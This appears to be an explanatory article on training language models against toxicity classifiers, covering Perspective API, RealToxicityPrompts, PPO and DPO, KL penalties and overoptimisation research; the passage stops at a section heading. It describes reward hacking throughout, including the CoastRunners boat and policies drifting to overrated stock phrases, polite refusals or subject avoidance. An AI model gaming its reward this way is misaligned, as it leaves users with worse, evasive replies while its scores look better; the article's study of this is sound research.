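# Proxy failure and reward hacking when language models are trained against toxicity measures

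## Toxicity scores and how a model is trained on them

A large language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next piece of text and drawing from those probabilities. It learns them from enormous quantities of web text, which contains insults, slurs and threats, so after this first stage of training the model produces some of those too. One way to reduce them is to have a second program score the model's replies for toxicity and to adjust the model until the scores improve. The score is a stand-in, or proxy, for what developers want, which is civil text that is still worth reading, and a model's score can improve without its text getting any closer to that goal.

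### What counts as toxic

Most of this research takes its definition from Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for moderators. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service also gives separate scores for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit text. The definition of toxicity concerns a reader's reaction, so polite instructions for poisoning a neighbour are not toxic in this sense, but an affectionate joke full of swearing might be.

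Readers differ in what they consider toxic. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five raters per comment. Raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. This overstates disagreement about everyday comments because the team deliberately oversampled borderline ones. But people also split on apparently clear cases. Only half of the participants agreed when Perspective gave a comment a 90% chance of being toxic. Ratings also varied with personal history. Other things equal, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for participants who identified as LGBTQ+.

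Annotators' beliefs also affect their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). More conservative annotators tended to give higher toxicity ratings to harmless posts in African American English. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the racism scale. Averaging the ratings doesn't remove these effects, because the average still depends on who the annotators are.

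### The classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a model that reads a text and returns a score. Perspective has used several models under the same name. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes the version in service in 2020 as a convolutional network (an older type of neural network) that had learned from comments on Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) presented its successor, which reads raw bytes, whereas most models read words or parts of words. Reading bytes helps with the misspellings and emoji that people use to get past filters. The newer model learned from 38 million labelled records, most of them English. A Perspective score from 2020 and one from 2023 may therefore come from quite different models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives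 December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service.

Researchers who want to run a toxicity classifier on their own machines often take RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that processes text but does not generate it, and train it further on data that Jigsaw has published. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages and about 2 million from Civil Comments, a news-site commenting platform that shut down in 2017. Raters of the Civil Comments data chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Up to ten people rated most comments. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) explains that each comment's label is the share of its raters who called it toxic.

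Unitary trained *unbiased-toxic-roberta* on Civil Comments, and s-nlp trained *roberta_toxicity_classifier* on the combined English parts of three Jigsaw datasets. The s-nlp model reaches an AUC of 0.98 on Jigsaw's first test set, which means that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 98% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms at one fixed cut-off, is only 0.76, so the model is better at ranking comments than at deciding which ones are toxic.

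A toxicity classifier's errors also follow patterns. Unitary warns that its models will probably flag a comment containing swear words, whatever its tone or intent. Identity words cause a similar problem. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 8% of the Civil Comments data is toxic, but 28% of the comments that mention gay people are, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. In the paper's tests on simple made-up sentences, Perspective's first model scored a toxic sentence on some other subject above a harmless one containing the word "homosexual" only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. Jigsaw added harmless examples to the training data and a later version reached 91%, though on real comments the improvement was mostly confined to short ones.

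By 2026 the field had largely moved to classifiers that are themselves large language models, according to the overview in *Opir* (2026). Meta's Llama Guard started the trend. It is a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that reads a conversation and a written policy listing six categories of harm, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Other classifiers of this kind include Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, which is derived from the open model Mistral-7B according to *ExpGuard* (2026). These classifiers cover more than rudeness. For example, *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) measures toxicity with Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, a similar model whose 14 categories include self-harm and privacy violations. A "toxicity rate" from such a study isn't comparable with a Perspective score, even though both are described as measuring toxicity.

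At Perspective's launch, Google's *When computers learn to swear* explained the score as similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Jigsaw also calibrates the score by rescaling the raw outputs, without changing their order, so that 0.8 means roughly that eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Because the score is a probability, not a degree of severity, a crude insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss. The RoBERTa classifiers estimate much the same quantity, since their labels are shares of raters, but their raw output needs checking against human votes before anyone reads it as a probability.

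Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's verdicts with their own judgments. The two agreed for 88% of 100 web documents, but for only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The correlation between their judgments and Perspective's scores also fell, from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small, but the drop is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model on the scores, because every text the classifier scores during training is machine-written.

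### Measuring a model with RealToxicityPrompts

The same paper introduced the test that most later work uses. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, which the model under test continues 25 times, adding up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. Perspective then scores the continuations.

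The main metric is expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among each prompt's samples, averaged over all prompts. For example, suppose the samples for one prompt score 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15, and those for another score 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.08. The maxima are 0.70 and 0.10, so the expected maximum toxicity is 0.40. The plain average of all eight scores is about 0.16, which would hide the one bad continuation. A related metric, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one sample scoring 0.5 or above, which is one in two here.

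GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on harmless ones. For 48% of the harmless prompts, at least one of its 25 continuations was toxic. The other four models in the study did about as badly.

Expected maximum toxicity depends heavily on the number of samples, because a maximum can only stay the same or rise as samples are added. With no prompt, GPT-2 scored 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100. Scores from papers that use different sample counts are therefore not directly comparable.

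In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, an interview from 2023, Jigsaw's engineering lead Lucy Vasserman called the test the standard one and listed Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among its users. (She was speaking of her own product, though the research literature of those years bears her out.)

Gehman and colleagues also tried to lower the toxicity scores. Blocking a list of bad words only reduced GPT-2's score on harmless prompts from 0.51 to 0.48, while further training on non-toxic documents reduced it to 0.37. Unlike these methods, reward training optimizes the model for the classifier's score.

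### The training loop

Reward training usually starts from a model that already has some training on examples of good replies. The trainer makes two copies of this model, keeping one frozen as the reference model and training the other, which is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here, the actions are tokens. Training then repeats four steps.

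1. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, drawing at random from its own probabilities.
2. A scorer reads each finished reply and returns a number, the reward.
3. The trainer subtracts a penalty for drift from the reference model.
4. An algorithm adjusts the policy so that replies with a high net reward become more likely and those with a low one less likely.

The penalty compares how probable a reply is under the policy and under the reference model. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write a certain reply, the trainer takes the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3, and multiplies it by a weight, β. With β at 0.1, the reply loses 0.23 points of reward. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own replies is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference model. A small β lets the policy move further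 to increase its reward.

Penalizing drift from the reference model is useful because the reference model writes fluent, fairly ordinary text, and the scorer is most reliable on text that resembles its training data. A policy that drifts far from the reference model may produce replies that the scorer rates too highly.

The usual algorithm for the fourth step is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). It compares each reply's reward with the expected reward for that prompt, makes replies that score above it more likely, and limits how much any single update can change the policy. PPO continually needs fresh samples, so the scorer runs throughout training.

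DPO (direct preference optimisation) replaces the loop with a fixed collection of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt. Training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. The change in each reply's probability is measured against the reference model, and β again controls drift. The pairs often come from human raters, but any of the scorers above can supply them by scoring two generated replies, with the one scored as less toxic marked as preferred.

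PPO and DPO can both train a model on the same toxicity judgments, but they don't receive the same information. Ordinary DPO uses only which reply in a pair scored lower, so a pair with toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.03 counts as much as a pair with scores of 0.02 and 0.90. DPO also doesn't score what the policy writes as it changes. The policy can therefore learn to exploit only those weaknesses of the scorer that are already present in the pairs, whereas under PPO it can find new ones.

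### Three rewards

The simplest reward comes from a toxicity classifier that stays fixed while the policy learns. The reward is one minus the toxicity score, or a similar transformation. It takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure whether a reply answers the question. A reply about the weather gets the same reward as a helpful one if their toxicity scores are equal.

A preference model learns to score replies from comparisons in which people (or another AI system) see two replies to a prompt and choose the better one. In the standard method, the gap between two scores sets the probability that the higher-scoring reply is preferred: a gap of zero means even odds, a gap of one about 73%, and a gap of two about 88%. The score then serves as the reward in training, so toxicity affects the reward only to the extent that it influenced the raters. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju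 (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, using PPO and DPO from the same starting point. Toxicity hardly changed. One reason is that the chosen and rejected replies differed little in toxicity: 5.7% of the chosen replies scored above 0.5 on Perspective, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. Initial fine-tuning on the chosen replies slightly raised toxicity, and the PPO or DPO training that followed roughly cancelled the rise. The preference model used for PPO was also an imprecise predictor of the raters' choices, matching them in only 69% of held-out comparisons.

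A combined reward includes a toxicity score and at least one other term, most often a preference score. The trainer can add the two, multiply them, or apply the toxicity term only above some threshold. The choice affects which replies score highest, and no setting is neutral. For example, a bland reply might have a preference score of 0.5 and a toxicity score of 0.02, while a blunt but useful one has 1.5 and 0.30. If the trainer subtracts toxicity at a weight of 1, the blunt reply scores higher, 1.20 to 0.48. At a weight of 5, the bland reply scores higher, 0.40 to 0. If the penalty starts only at a toxicity of 0.5, the blunt reply scores higher at any weight.

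### When the score and the aim come apart

All three rewards are proxies, so they are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. When a language model is trained on a proxy, the score and the true quality typically rise together for a while, but with further training, called overoptimisation, only the score keeps rising.

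In reward hacking, the policy raises the proxy score while the intended quality stalls or falls. In a well-known example, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described in 2016 an agent that their team had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which the player earns points by hitting targets along the course. The team used the points as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the course, but on average it outscored human players by about 20%.

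Specification gaming is the broader term for any behaviour that satisfies a stated objective literally without achieving its purpose, whether the objective is a reward, a written instruction or a rule in a contest. Reward hacking is the case where the objective is a reward, so the boat is an example of both.

Neither term covers every mistake a scorer makes. If a classifier overrates the toxicity of harmless sentences containing the word "gay", that is an error even when no model is trained on it, and for a moderator it is an ordinary false positive. It leads to reward hacking if a policy trained on that classifier learns to change the subject whenever gay people come up, because doing so improves its toxicity score.

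## What optimisation does to an imperfect toxicity score

A short formula gives the policy with the highest net reward for any reward, reference model and penalty weight β. Applying it to a few replies, which takes only a pocket calculator, shows how a fairly accurate toxicity score can first improve a model and then make it worse than it was before training.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

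Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of giving reply y, π(y) the policy's probability of giving it, and r(y) its reward. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sums run over all possible replies. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

β Σ π(y) log[π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]

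The quantities π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, turns them into a policy:

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The training objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π⋆. The term β log Z is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π⋆ maximises the objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof line by line, following *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat the reference model as a prior belief about which replies are good, the reward as new evidence, and π⋆ as the updated belief.

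Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible reply. PPO can only move towards π⋆ by sampling, and it may stop well short. The formula still shows the direction in which training pushes. For any two replies, it gives

π⋆(y₁) / π⋆(y₂) = π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

For a given β, training changes the relative probability of two replies by a factor that depends only on the difference between their rewards and grows exponentially with it. If one reply scores 0.1 higher than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 148 at β = 0.02. The same exponential applies to errors in the score, which is why Gans (2026) warns in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that this kind of training can amplify a misaligned reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect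 as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward.

### Four replies to an angry comment

Here is an example with invented numbers. A user posts an angry comment, and the model has four possible replies. True quality is the score from 0 to 1 that careful readers would give each reply. The classifier score is one minus the toxicity score, and the combined reward is the average of the classifier score and the preference score.

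| Reply | Reference probability | True quality | Classifier score | Preference score | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: civil answer | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.875 |
| B: insult | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.150 |
| C: stock phrase | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.645 |
| D: polite refusal | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.940 |

These are decent scorers. All three rate the insult lowest, far below the civil answer. The classifier rates the civil answer slightly below the stock phrase and the refusal, which is plausible because the civil answer has to mention what the user is angry about. The preference model rates the refusal slightly above the civil answer, although careful readers would rate the refusal less than half as high.

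Before training, average true quality is 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.54. The next table shows the best policy for the classifier reward. Only differences between scores affect the policy, so the table gives each score relative to reply A's 0.90 to keep the numbers small. The factor is exp(difference/β), and the weight is the factor times the reference probability.

| Reply | Difference from A | Factor, β = 0.1 | Weight | Probability | Factor, β = 0.02 | Weight | Probability |
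|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.660 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.092 |
| B | −0.80 | 0.0003 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| C | +0.09 | 2.46 | 0.123 | 0.162 | 90.0 | 4.501 | 0.826 |
| D | +0.03 | 1.35 | 0.135 | 0.178 | 4.48 | 0.448 | 0.082 |
| Total | | | 0.758 | 1 | | 5.449 | 1 |

At β = 0.1, true quality is 0.660 × 0.9 + 0.162 × 0.3 + 0.178 × 0.4 = 0.71. At β = 0.02, it is 0.092 × 0.9 + 0.826 × 0.3 + 0.082 × 0.4 = 0.36, well below the starting value. The average toxicity score falls from 0.37 at the start to 0.08 at β = 0.1 and 0.02 at β = 0.02, so anyone who looked only at the classifier would see steady improvement.

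The same steps give the results for the other two rewards.

| Reward | Its own score: start, β = 0.1, β = 0.02 | True quality: start, β = 0.1, β = 0.02 | KL in nats: β = 0.1, β = 0.02 | Main reply at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.63, 0.92, 0.98 | 0.54, 0.71, 0.36 | 0.48, 2.14 | C (83%) |
| Preference | 0.61, 0.88, 0.95 | 0.54, 0.72, 0.42 | 0.60, 2.11 | D (97%) |
| Combined | 0.62, 0.89, 0.93 | 0.54, 0.76, 0.48 | 0.52, 1.60 | D (84%) |

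Quality improves at first because the insult disappears. It makes up 35% of the reference model's replies but less than 0.1% at β = 0.1 under all three rewards. After that, the score can rise further only through the choice among the three polite replies, and none of the scorers ranks the best of them first. True quality peaks near β = 0.2 for all three rewards, at between 0.74 and 0.77, so there is already some overoptimisation at β = 0.1.

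An overrated reply that is initially rare overtakes a more common one only when optimisation is strong enough. The reference model gives the civil answer ten times as often as the stock phrase, so the classifier policy gives the stock phrase more often only when exp(0.09/β) exceeds 10, which requires β below about 0.039.

The combined reward does best at both settings because the preference model gives the stock phrase 0.30, which pulls the phrase's average down to 0.645. Averaging helps much less with the refusal, because both scorers rate it too highly. The combined policy also does better at β = 0.02 partly because it moved less far from the reference model. At β = 0.013 it would have moved 2.11 nats, as far as the preference policy, and its quality would also be 0.42. This is one reason to compare policies at matched KL.

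### Measuring overoptimisation

The table above lists true quality, but in real training it has to be measured by asking people, and tracing a whole curve takes a great many judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller preference models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised against them while tracking the gold score.

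They optimised with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the preference model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the language model, but the chosen replies follow a different distribution from the original ones, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.64 nats for the best of 4 replies and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

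In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the preference model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each, with distance d defined as the square root of the KL divergence. The constants a and b below are their α and β, renamed because β is already the penalty weight here.

- Best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

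The constant a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly the gain wears off. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently, returning to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. The paper acknowledges that this second curve can't be right very close to zero, where its slope would be infinite. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

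Larger preference models had a smaller b, so policies could optimise against them for longer before quality fell. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the preference models were barely better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced the benefit of optimisation because the larger policy started out better. Its gold score still peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL can't be used to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

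Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to replies unlike those in the preference model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the preference model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any increase in the proxy is real and half is noise, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

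The gold model is also a weakness of the experiment, because it is a neural network of the same family as the models trained on its labels and may share some of their errors. The setup also leaves out the gap between raters' choices and what people want. That gap is large in toxicity training because raters disagree so much about what is toxic.

Later work has extended these results to other methods and newer models. DPO and its relatives also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to optimise against. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's replies. They found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so the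 rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move given the amount of preference data, which the 2022 curves had left unclear. In their simplified theory, the largest possible gain in true reward is

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true reward among replies, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise this ceiling, and it gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Because M appears inside a logarithm, ten times as much data justifies at most about 2.3 more nats of drift.

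In their experiment, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for preference models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-n and the π⋆ formula to a fixed pool of 8,192 replies for each test prompt, a larger version of the four-reply table. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M (R² = 0.992 for the smallest model). Plain log M fitted that model almost as well (R² = 0.990), but the square root fitted better in tests on the two larger models. Both curves imply sharply diminishing returns to data. The experiment used no policy training or human raters, so it doesn't settle how far a PPO run can safely go.

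### When the KL penalty fails

In the four-reply example, raising the score a lot requires moving a long way from the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this isn't true of every reward. They split the proxy reward into true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high reward with a KL divergence close to zero and no improvement in quality. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

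A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the reference model's chance of a reply scoring above t is 1/t³. Replies scoring above 1,000 occur once in a billion. A policy that gives such replies once in a thousand, and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference model, raises its average reward by at least about 1. The KL divergence is roughly 0.001 × log(0.001/0.000000001), or about 0.013 nats. If the policy instead gives replies scoring above 1,000,000 once in a million, the average rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. If those replies score highly purely because of an error, the output is no better than before, and 99.9999% of it is unchanged.

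With a light tail, extreme replies are too rare for this to work. If the chance of scoring above t is exp(−t), the same increase in average reward requires about 1 nat, however extreme the replies the policy favours. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without bound as β approaches zero.

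They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model derived from Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards appeared approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, although Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Using the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise a policy's average reward by less than 0.03, a small gain for so much divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out others with a better trade-off.

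If reward models are light-tailed, the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depend on quality. In their example, average replies have large random errors and very good or very bad ones have none. The highest scores then all go to average replies, so optimisation leads back to average quality even though the tails are light. Similarly, the classifier in the four-reply example scores the civil answer and the insult exactly right but overrates the stock phrase by 0.69.

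A toxicity score between 0 and 1 can't cause catastrophic Goodhart, because a bounded score has no extreme values. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the change in the average of any such score to √(KL/2). A policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats therefore can't have raised its score, or lowered its true quality on the same scale, by more than 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, the full range of the score, so ordinary overoptimisation is still possible, as in the four-reply example, where no score exceeds 1. The protection also disappears if the trainer uses the classifier's unbounded raw output instead of the probability, or adds an unbounded preference score to it.

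Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to large increases in a reply's probability. In the example with the 1/t³ tail, moving to replies that score above 1,000 produces a KL divergence of 0.013 nats but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of 6.9 nats. Moving to replies that score above a million raises the Rényi divergence to 13.8 nats, so the penalty no longer shrinks as replies become more extreme. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, higher orders of Rényi divergence also kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than the KL penalty did.

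### Errors that do no harm

The π⋆ formula gives the end point of training but not the path to it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied that path for policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. They found that some scoring errors don't affect the path, while others speed up learning. At each moment, policy gradient methods raise or lower a reply's probability in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward.

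A reply with a below-average reward therefore loses probability whether its score is somewhat low or very low. If the classifier in the four-reply example scored the insult 0.30 instead of 0.10, the insult would still disappear and true quality at β = 0.1 would still be 0.71. Shang and colleagues call such errors benign.

Errors on replies that the initial policy hardly ever gives are also benign, but only for a limited time. The proof requires the initial probability of such replies to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially during training. This fits the four-reply example, where overrating a stock phrase that starts at 5% of replies does little damage at first, but the phrase eventually dominates the policy.

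The beneficial errors give mediocre replies too low a score. Suppose a model usually answers complaints with a passable brush-off and only rarely with a good answer. Because the brush-off scores above average and is already likely, training reinforces it strongly, and the policy may concentrate on it before learning much about the good answer. In one of the paper's simulations, the best reply had a reward of 1, a mediocre reply 0.8 and all others −1. The policy moved to the mediocre reply and stalled there. When Shang and colleagues wrongly gave the mediocre reply −1 as well, the policy went straight to the best one. The rarer the best reply was at the start, the more time the error saved. By the same reasoning, an error that gives a bad reply a middling score can slow training even when the score is too low to cause reward hacking.

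The theory assumes a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact knowledge of the average reward, so the team also tested its practical value by training four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the truth. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair of replies as equally bad. A version that ignored the mistakes that were probably harmless usually better predicted which reward model would produce the best policy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. An AUC also treats all misordered pairs alike, so the 0.98 that s-nlp's toxicity classifier reaches gives little idea of what a policy trained on it will do.

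### Early stopping and the KL penalty as remedies

The simplest defence against overoptimisation is to stop training early, or to save copies of the policy during training and go back to a better one. The KL penalty has a similar purpose, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

Gao and colleagues found no advantage in the penalty over early stopping. They trained policies with several penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how far a policy had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, as stopping earlier would have. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also used PPO, which already limits the size of each update.

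With either remedy, the trainer still does not know where true quality peaks. In the four-reply example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the classifier score from 0.91 to 0.98 but reduces true quality from 0.74 to 0.36, so the classifier score alone cannot locate the peak. To find it, the trainer needs to score saved copies of the policy with a held-out judge, a scorer that played no part in training.

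Choosing the best stopping point does not correct the scorer's errors. The civil answer has a true quality of 0.9, but none of the three policies exceeds 0.77 at any value of β. At the classifier policy's best point, the stock phrase is about twice as common as before training. Optimising further without losing quality requires a better reward.

Unlike a fixed toxicity classifier, a reward model can be retrained on the policy's latest replies. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if the fitted constants stayed the same each time, splitting a distance d into k rounds with a fresh reward model for each would add b × d × log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes retraining as slowing overoptimisation, with smaller gains in each round.

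Another way is to lower the reward where the score is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this from the KL-penalised objective. It replaces the average of the plausible scores r with −β log of the average of exp(−r/β). For example, suppose two equally credible classifiers give the stock phrase 0.99 and 0.59. Their average is 0.79, but at β = 0.1 the formula gives 0.66, which is closer to the lower score. As β shrinks, the result approaches the lower score itself, so the adjustment is strongest where optimisation is strongest. The formula lowers the reward only if the classifiers disagree, so if both give the stock phrase 0.99, its reward stays at 0.99.

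## Training against a fixed toxicity classifier

A fixed toxicity classifier is the easiest reward to set up, because someone else has already collected the ratings and trained it. The *trl documentation*, Hugging Face's manual for its training library, describes a typical run. The trainer gives the model toxic prompts, scores its continuations with a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier, and uses PPO to make the neutral ones more likely. Anyone who follows this recipe still has to choose the classifier, the number to use as the reward, the text to score and the prompts.

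### Setting up the reward

The choice of classifier determines what the policy learns to avoid. Hate speech attacks people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, while toxicity also includes ordinary rudeness, so a policy trained against a hate-speech classifier may still call its users idiots. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found studies that used toxicity scores to measure hate speech without mentioning the difference.

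The reward can be either the classifier's probability that a reply is harmless or its raw output, called a logit. A run described on the model-hosting site FriendliAI uses one minus the toxicity probability, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The rescaling doubles every difference in reward, which has the same effect as halving β. The course code in the forum thread *Difficulty understanding Roberta reward model behavior* uses the raw logit for "not hate".

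Rewarding the probability and rewarding the logit can produce very different policies. For a classifier with a single output, the logit is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the reply is harmless. Reducing a reply's toxicity from 0.90 to 0.50 raises the probability reward by 0.40, while reducing it from 0.02 to 0.001 raises it by 0.019. The same reductions raise the logit reward by 2.2 and 3.0, so the policy gains more from making a harmless reply blander than from toning down an insult. The classifier in the course code has two outputs, one for "not hate" and one for "hate", and the probability depends only on the difference between them. A reply that raises both outputs equally therefore earns a higher logit reward even though the estimated probability of hate is unchanged.

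The trainer can score the reply alone or together with the prompt. After a very toxic prompt, the combined text may score above 0.9 whatever the reply is, which leaves little difference in reward between a good reply and a bad one. Scoring the reply alone avoids this but ignores the context. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, gave their raters the example "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses." A model that adds "in nice houses" to the rest of that sentence has completed an insult, although those three words are harmless by themselves.

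Reply length also affects the score. Welbl and colleagues point out that 20 tokens can be too few to judge, and that cutting a reply off at a fixed length can leave a fragment of an innocent word that looks like a swear word. They suggest longer samples that end at a sentence boundary. But Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a reply, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues note is missing from the published documentation. Scoring each sentence separately is one way to avoid this limit.

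Toxic prompts lead to more toxic replies, so the samples for one prompt differ more in reward, which gives PPO more training signal. The run on FriendliAI used only prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that scored at least 0.30 for toxicity. But some side effects, such as avoiding a subject, matter most on harmless prompts, so the test set should include harmless prompts if the training set leaves them out.

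### Reinforce-Detoxify

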